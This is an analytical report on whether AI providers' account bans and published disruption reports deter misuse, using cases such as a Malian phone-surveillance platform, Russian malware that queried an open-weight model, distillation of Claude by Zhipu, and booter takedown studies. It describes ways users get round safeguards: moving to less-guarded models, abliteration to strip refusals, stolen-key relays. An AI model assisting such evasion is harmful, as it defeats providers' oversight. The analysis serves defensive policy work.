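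CAISI's results also support this. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the best closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. Every model scored at least 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. All the models do too well on these tests for the scores to separate them, and routine summaries and translations are probably at least as easy for them.

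Neither institute tested translation, however, and some language work is hard. The user who tried to recruit informants in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude translated the replies as they came in and, in the role of an expert, checked the messages for dialect and military vocabulary. An open-weight model might make mistakes in this work that a Syrian would notice at once, and nobody has published a test that would show whether it does. Language errors matter less in propaganda posts. The reach of the Rybar network's tweets depended mainly on which accounts posted them, so slightly clumsier wording would have made little difference.

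Anthropic found none of the hackers in its September 2026 report using Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matches most of the Claude models they did use. A ban in early 2026 therefore delayed those hackers by some months, and by the end of the year they could have regained most of the capability they lost.

### Mali's surveillance platform

Anthropic described one ban that left the user's project running. The user, a single Claude subscriber who was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

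It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN, and looks for signs of secret meetings. It can also check people against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a written dossier on its owner.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant had Claude drop that requirement from the component that writes the dossiers, where the check is now off by default. According to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists.

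Claude wrote the software, but a language model on the platform's own machines writes the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the consultant, the design work done with Claude stopped, but Anthropic acknowledged that the ban did not affect the platform.

Designing a national interception system is long and difficult engineering, which is where open-weight models are weakest. On CAISI's private software test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. But turning phone records into a dossier is repetitive writing, and a fairly modest model can probably do it.

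Mali's intelligence service also had good reasons, unrelated to bans, to use a local model. It probably would not want to send a whole country's phone records to an American company. The ban took away the consultant's help with repairs and new features, but the service could replace that help with another coding model or another consultant, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

A ban might achieve more if it comes earlier. Anthropic caught the surveillance vendor S2T while its product was still in a pilot stage, and found no sign that the company had used the later stages on real people. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket and had a simulation toolkit that works offline.

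### Russian malware and a Chinese military user

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber emergency team, reported malware it called LAMEHUG. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, identified its user as APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard.

The program was disguised as an image generator. While it asked the victim what pictures to make, it sent hidden requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model by Alibaba. One request was for Windows commands to collect details of the computer and its network in a text file, and another was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text files from the victim's folders. The program ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers' server. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

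Any competent administrator could write such commands, and the hackers could have put them directly in the program. They presumably asked a model for the commands instead so that antivirus software would not find them in the file. The task was so easy that they did not need the best model available.

The LAMEHUG malware reached an open-weight model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could cancel those tokens, so the malware was about as easy to cut off as a hacker with a stolen Claude key. Only users who run the weights on machines they control can escape bans completely.

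OpenAI had closed Forest Blizzard's accounts sixteen months before Google saw the malware, but Google's report does not connect the two events. Hackers who put an access token in malware have to expect defenders to find it, whichever company issued it, and losing a stolen token for a free model does them little harm.

A Chinese case from 2026 is closer to the one in Mali. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. With Claude's help, the user built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through made 12 targets in Taiwan the default scenario. The user also connected the software to a model they ran on an internal network. Anthropic banned the user after twelve versions, which ended Claude's part in the development, but the software can presumably still run with the local model.

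### Why users still want closed models

If downloadable models were just as good for everything, fewer people would use false names and VPNs to reach Claude. This is an argument from revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people value from what they choose and what they give up to get it.

In May 2026 Anthropic cut off a platform that gave life scientists, some of them linked to military institutes, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its operator was using Claude again within days. They then changed the platform to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would probably refuse, but kept using Claude to develop the platform. Anthropic did not say whether those models were open-weight.

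Zhipu's conduct is even stronger evidence, because Zhipu makes the GLM models and could have used them for anything they did well enough. To improve GLM-5.3's hacking skills before its release, Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into puzzles and tried to collect Claude Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled so much of what they collected that they switched to two models they thought were less well guarded. A model from another American company supplied the solutions, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

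Zhipu's switch is good evidence that safeguards influence determined users, who will take an older model if its safeguards are weaker. It is much poorer evidence on whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one, because Zhipu needed a teacher model better than the student it was training, and a propaganda office has no such requirement.

Other users may prefer closed models for reasons unrelated to quality. One researcher, in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with it. Claude's classifiers blocked the subject on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. By then anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scores 148, or Kimi K2.6 for free. The researcher still went to some trouble to keep using Claude, perhaps out of habit or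 because the service was convenient.

The price people pay for closed models also indicates how strongly they prefer them. Buying stolen keys through the relay that Sysdig found shows only that the buyer values access to a closed model at about $30 a month. Renting the machines to run a large open-weight model could easily cost more, so even a buyer who thought the two models equally good might choose the relay.

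Providers also see only the users who stay or return. Suppose 100 state offices lose their accounts, and 90 of them switch to local models while ten come back through relays. The provider will find some of the ten, and its reports will make it look as if state offices can't do without its model.

Investigators occasionally learn of activity that didn't rely on an account with their company. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement showed ChatGPT a report on a campaign that had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. Moonshot and DeepSeek also exposed some of their users, such as the one with the Chengdu camera footage, by secretly forwarding requests to Anthropic. But these people all used online services. Anyone running a private copy of Kimi or DeepSeek could not have appeared in Anthropic's logs, so these cases can't show how many state offices already run one.

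### Distilled models

Distillation helps open-weight models catch up with closed ones. If a distiller publishes the new model's weights, anyone can use it, including people the closed model's provider has banned.

Distillation copies only a model's answers, so the new model comes without the original provider's classifiers, records and account bans. It learns to refuse harmful requests only if the copied answers include refusals or its developer trains it to refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried well-known tricks to get around its refusals. But anyone who has the weights can remove that behaviour with a technique called abliteration.

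It isn't clear how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.2. Graphistry's researchers suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The Zhipu traffic that Anthropic counted dates from June and July 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so most of that traffic probably came too late for it and was more useful for GLM-5.3.

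How much hacking skill a model gains through distillation is also in dispute. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation from a frontier model helped the new model towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when few of the copied exchanges dealt with those subjects. It gave no details of the experiments. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not complete any attacks on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that distillation may be part of the reason. If closed models refuse to write the final stages of an attack, a distiller has no examples of them to copy. General reasoning could still carry over, so the two findings may be compatible.

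A ban on a distiller could therefore matter to far more people than a ban on a single office. If it slowed the distiller down, every other banned user would have to wait longer for an equally good model to download. The measurements so far don't show such a delay. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI's gap for hacking narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in July 2026, and has since stayed about the same. Nobody knows how large these gaps would be without distillation, since the Chinese developers also do their own research.

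AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the strongest closed models before attackers get an unguarded equivalent. The delay helps much less against surveillance, because the people whose phones Lakana 360 monitors have nothing to patch, and the local model that writes their dossiers is already good enough for that task.

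## Evidence on deterrence from earlier takedowns

Even when a substitute exists, a ban could be worthwhile if it deterred people from returning, or from trying at all. In *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as making people believe that the harm to them from an action will outweigh the benefit they expect. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as prison or sanctions, while deterrence by denial convinces people that the attempt will fail. Disruption interrupts the work or makes it more expensive, whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

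Someone who weighs up costs and benefits will go ahead if

s × V > C + q × F

where V is the value of the finished work, s is the chance of finishing it, C is the cost in money and effort, q is the chance of punishment and F is how bad the punishment would be. Threats of punishment work by raising q or F, denial by lowering s, and disruption mostly by raising C.

An account ban hardly affects q or F, because a provider can't arrest or fine anybody and losing an account is a small penalty. A ban is denial only if the provider finds accounts so quickly that users don't expect to finish their work. Otherwise it is disruption, and the increase in C depends mainly on how long each replacement account lasts.

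The formula also assumes that the person using the account decides whether to continue. That is usually true of a criminal, who can quit when the work stops being profitable. In a state service, a superior orders the work and may never learn that a provider closed the account.

### Friction instead of threats

*Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2017) summarises the argument of two American strategists, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, that threats are the wrong tool against hackers. In 2011 the United States adopted a strategy of deterrence, which tries to avoid contact with opponents by threatening force. They argue that a government has to know who hackers are to punish them, and skilled hackers can hide their identity. They also think avoiding contact is impossible, because computer networks have no physical borders and everyone on them is connected,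 and that countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. They therefore wanted the United States to act against its opponents in cyberspace all the time, which they call persistent engagement.

This strategy does impose costs on opponents, but Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020) argued in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition* that those costs are a result of constant pressure, not how the strategy works. Lawfare's *Cost Imposition Is the Point* contrasts this with the view of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by the US Congress, which wants the costs to persuade opponents that hacking isn't worthwhile.

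Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, supported constant pressure on adversaries but argued that deterrence has a place alongside it. Their example was a reported operation by US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to stop the Internet Research Agency from interfering in the 2018 congressional elections. They thought the operation had reduced the risk to the elections, but that it might either deter Russia or prompt it to improve its methods. They quoted Jason Healey, who was less concerned with which of these would happen and said that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you".

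Persistent engagement fits an AI provider's position fairly well, because the provider's opponents are already its customers and it can close their accounts every day without knowing which government they work for. Account bans should then be judged by whether an operator gets less done, whether or not the operator is afraid. But a provider can apply this pressure only on its own service, and the pressure achieves little if the operator can recover easily.

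### No direct test

There appears to be no published controlled study of AI account bans. Such a study would have to compare banned users with similar users who weren't banned, and a provider can't responsibly leave a hacker's account open for an experiment. The provider also can't track anyone who moves to another company's model. It could still learn something from less dangerous rule-breakers, such as small resellers, by banning them in random order over several weeks and measuring how much of each one's traffic came back.

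The closest experiment is a simulation, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), which put 10 fraudulent AI agents and 100 honest ones on an artificial social network and banned a fifth of the fraudsters in each of five rounds. The remaining fraudsters studied the banned agents' public behaviour and changed their own. The share of fraudsters that the detector caught fell from about 90% to about 75%, and it banned no honest agents by mistake. This is some evidence that survivors learn from bans what to avoid. The simulation did not test deterrence, because its fraudsters had no option to give up.

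### Police raids on attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of deterrence come from police action against booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

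Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks using decoy computers that booters mistook for useful machines. They compared the results with the running totals that booters display on their own sites. Their model of the weekly count from June 2016 to April 2019 had roughly this form:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + β × (1 in the weeks affected by a police action, otherwise 0)

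In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains. The model's estimate of β for the following weeks was −0.393, which means attacks were about 32% below the level expected from the trend and season (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to study a larger operation. Police seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022 and 11 in May 2023, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters to catch and warn customers. The data on attacks came from two networks of decoys, alerts from a security company, and the booters' own totals.

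Multiplying the size of each fall by its length gives a rough figure for the total effect, in weeks' worth of normal attacks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
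| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizures, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| Seizures, May 2023 | No clear effect | None | None |

None of these effects lasted much more than three months. The actions that worked best generally made booters harder to find, either by removing many at once or by closing the forum where they advertised. The Mirai figure is less reliable because other events were disturbing the market at the time and the effect varied a lot between countries. Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect.

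The December figures may also be too high. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of the 2018 raid using internet providers' traffic and found a smaller reduction. Collier and colleagues suggested that it found less because it ignored seasonal changes. But Vu and colleagues noted that attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and treated their own estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

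Takedowns can also provoke more attacks. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

Of the 48 booters police took down in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never did. All 11 booters taken down in May 2023 came back. Nine of these had also returned after the December takedown, and this time they were faster, typically reopening within an hour of registering a new address. The returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered because new booters opened.

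An account ban, like a domain seizure, removes something cheap and leaves the person free. Losing visitors hurts a booter because it depends on customers for income, and a reseller of Claude accounts would have the same problem. A propaganda office that uses its own accounts has no customers to lose, so it would avoid the most lasting damage found in the booter study.

Booters and AI resellers also both depend on shared suppliers. Webstresser's closure seems to have taken down smaller booters that resold its attacks. Anthropic found Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi using the same pool of accounts, so a provider that shuts down a supplier may interrupt several users at once, including some it hasn't identified.

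The cheapest measure in these studies was a series of Google adverts that the National Crime Agency ran from December 2017 to June 2018, warning people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise, and growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues thought the adverts had kept new users out by correcting a common belief that booters were more or less legal. They doubted that the adverts had made people recalculate their risks. An AI provider's warning might similarly put off a curious student, but it is less likely to deter an intelligence officer, who already knows that the work is secret and why.

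Payment obstacles also discouraged ordinary customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to the vDOS booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although vDOS probably remained profitable. This suggests that stricter payment and identity checks could discourage resellers' ordinary customers too. The result may not apply to states, because a ministry can assign someone to obtain a foreign payment card.

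### Emotet

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet, one of the largest, delivered other gangs' malware. According to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021), authorities in eight countries took over at least 700 of its servers in January 2021. Police also arrested two people in Ukraine who ran its infrastructure, and used Emotet's own update system to remove it from infected machines.

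The Emotet botnet stayed offline for ten months after its takedown, until computers infected with TrickBot, another botnet, began to install it again in November 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point pointed out that TrickBot had itself survived an attempt to shut it down in October 2020.

Estimates of Emotet's recovery differ. Dark Reading reported Check Point's estimate that soon after Emotet returned, its activity was at least half its January 2021 level. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* found that Emotet's control servers were back in November 2021, but that the number of infected computers didn't grow much until January 2022 and was still below its peak. The two estimates measured different things, and a small number of machines can send a lot of malicious email.

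Other criminals have recovered much faster. Vu and colleagues mention that the LockBit ransomware gang resurfaced a week after an international operation against it. Emotet was absent for longer, but that doesn't show how much harm was prevented overall, because other malware distributors filled the gap.

An account ban probably disrupts a group for far less than the ten months that Emotet was down. Emotet's owners had to infect a new set of computers, which took skill and time, whereas a banned user only needs a new login. A ban would be more like the Emotet takedown if a hacker's agents kept their instructions and target lists only inside the banned account, but GTG-20006 and similar groups run their own software around the model and can connect that software to another model.

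Emotet returned through TrickBot, a partner network that police had left running when they dismantled Emotet. A hacker who uses several companies' models can likewise fall back on another provider when one closes the account, so a ban should keep the hacker out for longer if the providers act together.

### Doppelganger

Meta's campaign against Doppelganger is closer to an AI provider's work than any police raid is, because Meta, which owns Facebook, can remove accounts and block links but can't arrest anyone. Doppelganger is a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news organisations to weaken support for Ukraine. Meta has attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and Social Design Agency.

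Meta first exposed the Russian operation Doppelganger in September 2022. That November, Meta (2022) reported that the operators had set up hundreds of new websites as it blocked their domains. A year after the first removals, Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) described Doppelganger as the most persistent Russian operation the company had taken down since 2017. By then, Doppelganger had added the United States and Israel to its original targets of France, Germany and Ukraine.

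Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) contained its tenth update on the operation in nearly two and a half years. By then the operators had stopped posting links to their fake news sites on Meta's apps, probably because Meta kept blocking them, and were posting pictures with a few words on them instead. Meta said that it blocked most attempts to buy advertisements or obtain accounts before anyone saw the results.

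Meta had no control group and was judging its own success, but one detail helps distinguish the effect of its removals from a change of plan in Moscow. In mid-November 2024, Doppelganger paused its attempts to reach people in the United States, Ukraine and Poland through Meta's apps, but apparently not on other platforms. If the clients had lost interest in those countries, the operators would presumably have paused everywhere. Meta's pressure more likely shifted the work to other platforms.

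The operation was still running in 2025, even after the European Union sanctioned the two companies in 2023 and the US Treasury did so in 2024. Meta expects such campaigns to continue however badly they perform, because clients pay the operators to keep trying.

Users in other operations have also adapted to removals. A network in Benin that posted about French politics began with real users' accounts. After Meta removed them, the network switched to fake and stolen accounts and used proxies to appear to be in France. Meta still traced it to a consulting firm, but the removals had made this harder. Keeping persistent groups off a platform can also take a lot of work. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets of a single terrorist organisation that was trying to return.

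The earlier takedowns involved the same kinds of people as the AI cases, including contractors with government clients, so operators banned from AI services should be similarly persistent. But each ban probably achieves less than a social media takedown. When Meta deletes a Facebook page, the operator loses its followers, and Meta can stop a post from reaching anybody on its apps. An AI provider controls neither the audience nor the finished text, so a propagandist who has already copied articles out of ChatGPT can still publish them after the ban.

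Platforms can also deter deception without removing accounts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that accounts with a false location became less active once X showed users where accounts were based. Showing locations makes pretending less worthwhile only when an audience can see the label, and chatbot users have no such audience.

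When a service becomes less welcoming, its users may move to its rivals. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied the closure of a major site for nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, as a US law against such images was about to take effect. Activity rose on 4chan and two other websites and stayed higher, and some new contributors appeared. On one of the websites the rise began before the closure, so the closure can't explain all of it. The researchers concluded that users knew about the law and were not deterred. Banned AI users could likewise move to open-weight models, but nobody could count their activity if they ran the models on private machines.

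### Chinese hacking after 2014

China is the strongest apparent case of a state being deterred. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. FireEye's count of intrusions active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

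MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some people in the Obama administration took the decline as proof that their approach had worked. But it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The indictments fit the timing much better, but FireEye thought there were several causes.

- **Public exposure.** Mandiant's report on APT1 in February 2013 made Chinese hacking a political issue in Washington. But the monthly count was still above 70 more than a year later, so exposure alone can't have had a quick effect.
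- **Reform in China.** Xi was centralising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private purposes, which could include hacking for paying companies. A commentary in Lawfare suggested that American exposure had helped Xi to do what he already wanted, which made it closer to cooperation than coercion.
- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only what it detected, largely on its customers' networks. Hackers who had become more careful would look like hackers who had stopped. FireEye itself called the remaining threat more focused and calculated.

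FireEye's monthly chart also combines 182 intrusions in the United States with 80 elsewhere. Separate charts would have helped distinguish the effect of American indictments from that of a reform of the Chinese army, because the indictments should have protected American companies more than Japanese or German ones, while the reform should have reduced hacking everywhere.

The groups responded differently. One used the same tools and servers for two years while breaking into chemical companies. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one in late 2014, but kept using some that had been exposed. A third stopped attacking organisations in the United States and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers. Thirteen groups were active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. By 2019,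 Miller and Pollard wrote that Chinese theft of intellectual property was continuing "apace".

Little of this applies to a ban by a private company. The pressure on Beijing included criminal charges, the prospect of sanctions and a meeting between presidents, and it may have worked only because Xi wanted changes of his own. The case suggests that a state's hackers can cut back quickly when their superiors tell them to. A ban affects the hackers but not their superiors, unless the provider's findings prompt a government to act, and that would be an effect of public naming more than of the ban.

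### What to expect from a ban

These cases support three predictions about AI accounts, though none of them tests a ban directly.

A ban should cause a temporary drop in misuse, and how long it lasts will depend on what the user has to rebuild. An office that needs only a new login may recover in days, while a reseller that has to win back customers may take weeks. Repeated bans of the same kind will probably do less each time, because the remaining users have learnt to recover. Vu and colleagues found this pattern among booters, and Alibaba's quick switch to a second pool of accounts suggests that large distillers have already learnt to recover.

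Users who return will change whatever they think gave them away, most likely their connections, payment details and working language, which are easy to alter. The work itself is harder to disguise, as the return of Stop News showed. Police can't see a booter's new customer list, but an AI provider can read the requests made from a new account. The provider loses this advantage if the user moves to another company's model or a private one.

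Bans should deter weaker actors more than state services. Volunteers, students and small contractors have to pay for each replacement themselves, and some will give up, as 23 booter operators did in December 2022. A state service has staff, money and several ways of reaching a model, and will keep working until someone cancels the task. This prediction would be wrong if state-linked clusters regularly vanished after a ban and did not reappear with any other provider. No single company can check that, so providers would have to compare their records of the same clusters over many months.

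## What publishing disruption reports achieves

A banned user finds out about the ban at once, but other people usually learn of it only if the provider publishes the case. Publishing may help another company recognise the same hackers, for example, or prompt a government to act.

Anthropic said it published its September 2026 cases because it felt a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hoped to help other AI developers spot similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI likewise wants the industry and the public to get better at identifying and avoiding such threats.

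In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) list six aims a government might have when it accuses another state of hacking: to set norms, coerce the opponent, waste the opponent's time and money, help defenders, build ties with allies, or improve its own standing. They argue that success depends on the aim, and that more accusations are not always better. An AI company could have any of these aims, including ones it doesn't mention.

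### Helping others find the same actor

*The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations*, a 2020 study by students at Columbia SIPA, examined eight hacking groups after public reports and indictments. One was APT1, which Mandiant linked to a Chinese army unit in February 2013. The defence company Lockheed Martin reported an immediate drop in malicious activity against its networks after Mandiant's report. In March 2014, according to the study, the security company ThreatConnect found APT1 still using web domains that Mandiant and others had published. Published traces can therefore help defenders for a long time if the hackers are careless.

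Thousands of organisations can search their networks for a domain or a file fingerprint, so it makes sense to publish these. Other traces are useful only to AI providers. For example, if a hacker's program sends the same instruction with every request, other providers can search their logs for it. The provider that discovers the instruction could share it with them privately, without alerting the hacker.

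In the clearest cases where one company's information led another to accounts on its own service, the companies shared that information privately. Microsoft passed its findings to OpenAI before their joint announcement in 2024. Public reports have been more useful for connecting new cases to old ones. Anthropic relied on public reporting to connect GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, with Midnight Blizzard.

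Naming a state may also make defenders work faster. Egloff and Smeets quote Anne Neuberger, then head of the Cybersecurity Directorate at the US National Security Agency, on why the agency publicly tied the use of one software flaw to Russian military intelligence. She said network administrators have more flaws than they have time to fix, and she had seen them move quickly when they heard that a foreign intelligence service was using a particular one. She gave no figures, but the effect is plausible.

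Defenders also need to know how attackers got in. Nextgov's *Preventative Cyber Measures Require More than the Mere 'Whodunit'* (2015) described a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which found that companies and governments mostly shared internet addresses and file fingerprints. RAND wanted them to also share how attackers had breached victims' defences.

Even good advice can arrive too late to help. According to a blog post by jcmunera (2026) on the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach report, organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions they knew about. By contrast, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours.

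### Victims, governments and the public

A provider can warn a hacked company privately, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, so the company does not need a public report to learn of the attack. Warning the targets of surveillance is much harder. Anthropic could hardly have contacted the ten Chinese citizens whom a police academy student had listed for "control" without some risk that the police would notice. A public description may be the only practical warning for people like them. For example, an Iranian who reads that security units built a Firefox extension disguised as a prayer timetable can check their browser. No study seems to have measured how many people at risk see such reports.

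Governments read reports by private companies. Ash Carter, then the US defense secretary, said in a 2015 speech that when security companies expose a group of hackers, "we take notice and share that information". The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes the speech and adds that companies' accusations can spare the US government the diplomatic consequences of making them itself.

AI companies' reports have sometimes led governments to act, though not always as the companies wanted, since they can't choose which government responds or why. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report led to a congressional hearing, and its September 2026 report prompted China's internet regulator to investigate whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent users' data to Claude.

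Disruption reports give the public information that would be hard to get otherwise. Anthropic's September report included the case of a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office. With an AI assistant, that office now produced thousands of investigations a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, which is more useful to know than the name of any one office.

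Details get lost as the press passes these findings on. The Next Web kept Anthropic's cautious wording about Midnight Blizzard but repeated CyberScoop's mistake of attributing the whole Hunan operation to two undergraduates.

### What exposed groups did next

Mandiant's report on APT1 is the best-known example of naming a state's hackers. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* says that the group shut down immediately, and that this encouraged the United States to keep naming and indicting foreign hackers. The Columbia students' timeline shows a slower and less complete effect:

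- **19 February 2013:** Mandiant publishes its report.
- **20 February:** APT1 changes the registration details of five malicious domains.
- **25 March:** Mandiant sees the group resume activity.
- **22 July:** Activity is back to normal, 153 days after the report.
- **19 May 2014:** The United States indicts five members, after which all recognisable activity stops.

Another Chinese group, APT10, stopped after public reports and indictments. Most of the other groups in the study were interrupted briefly, if at all, and the students thought exposure might even make hackers more resilient by forcing them to rebuild. The students relied on public sources and interviews, so they could not see what the groups did between public reports, and a group that replaced all its tools would have looked as if it had stopped.

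APT1 probably suffered more than most because it used a lot of custom software. Egloff and Smeets point out that exposing an expensive, previously unknown tool sets its owner back, but exposing the use of a public tool has almost no effect on the user. A chatbot account is similar to a public tool, so a report that reveals only that a ministry used ChatGPT should do little damage, while one that also reveals the ministry's servers and malware could do more.

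Egloff and Smeets also doubt that exposure always shames the accused. It hurts a state that wants to look law-abiding but may please one that wants to look dangerous. They imagine the Islamic State briefly knocking out British government websites. An official accusation would bring the group the attention it wanted and make a minor attack look frightening. A propaganda contractor might show clients a disruption report as proof that its work matters.

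Disruption reports may be more effective when they ridicule an operation than when they try to shame the people behind it. OpenAI reported that hardly anyone had seen the posts attacking Sanae Takaichi, and that the Russian operators in Latin America had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. If the operators' superiors read this, they will learn that they have been paying for very little. No public evidence shows whether any client has cut a budget as a result.

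### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Case reports can't show what is typical, because companies choose the most striking cases. The largest published sample is the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. The researchers selected them from a larger number that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to compare with the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

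The study found 13,873 examples of 482 techniques. Most of the help came before an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) had used AI for preparation such as writing malware. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor measure of skill.

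Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a user with clear intentions but no known victim would still score above zero.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers saw this as evidence that hackers were using AI more dangerously. They acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise, though it could explain more than readers might expect.

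The share of dangerous hackers in a provider's sample can rise just because its investigators get better at finding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 dangerous hackers and 800 minor ones use a model throughout the year. In the first half, the provider documents 20% of the dangerous hackers and 10% of the minor ones, so its sample has 40 dangerous and 80 minor hackers, and 33% are dangerous. In the second half, it documents 50% of the dangerous hackers and still 10% of the minor ones. The sample now has 100 dangerous and 80 minor hackers, so 56% are dangerous.

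The real rise probably has several causes. The accounts in the second half more often used AI for work inside a victim's network, which fits the many agent-run attacks that Anthropic and Google described in 2026. The score also counts the model's contribution, so a better model could raise it even if the same people attempted the same attacks.

Choosing well-documented accounts also skews the sample, because a coding agent leaves a record of every step, while a few questions in a chat window may leave too little to classify. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, perhaps partly for this reason.

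The study can't show how common misuse is without the total number of users and the share of hackers that Anthropic misses. A sample of 832 accounts could come from a provider that catches most hackers or from one that catches a tenth of them. The study also can't show how many hackers work for states, because Anthropic anonymised the accounts, apart from identifying GTG-1002 as one of the users.

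According to jcmunera, Verizon's 2026 report used 11 months of this data and described 793 "unique threat actors". Guru and colleagues use "actor" for a single account, and one group can have many accounts (the two Iranian security units had 16), so the 793 may represent far fewer groups.

TechTarget reported that attackers had used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques". Fifteen was the median per attacker, but a reader could easily mistake it for the total. Verizon brought Anthropic's findings to many more security staff, but it didn't confirm them independently, because its report uses the same logs as Anthropic's.

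Anthropic also used the study to train its detection systems to look for the behaviour of the highest-scoring users, and to start discussions with MITRE about adding AI agents' behaviour to the catalogue. These may be the study's most useful results, and neither depends on knowing how common misuse is.

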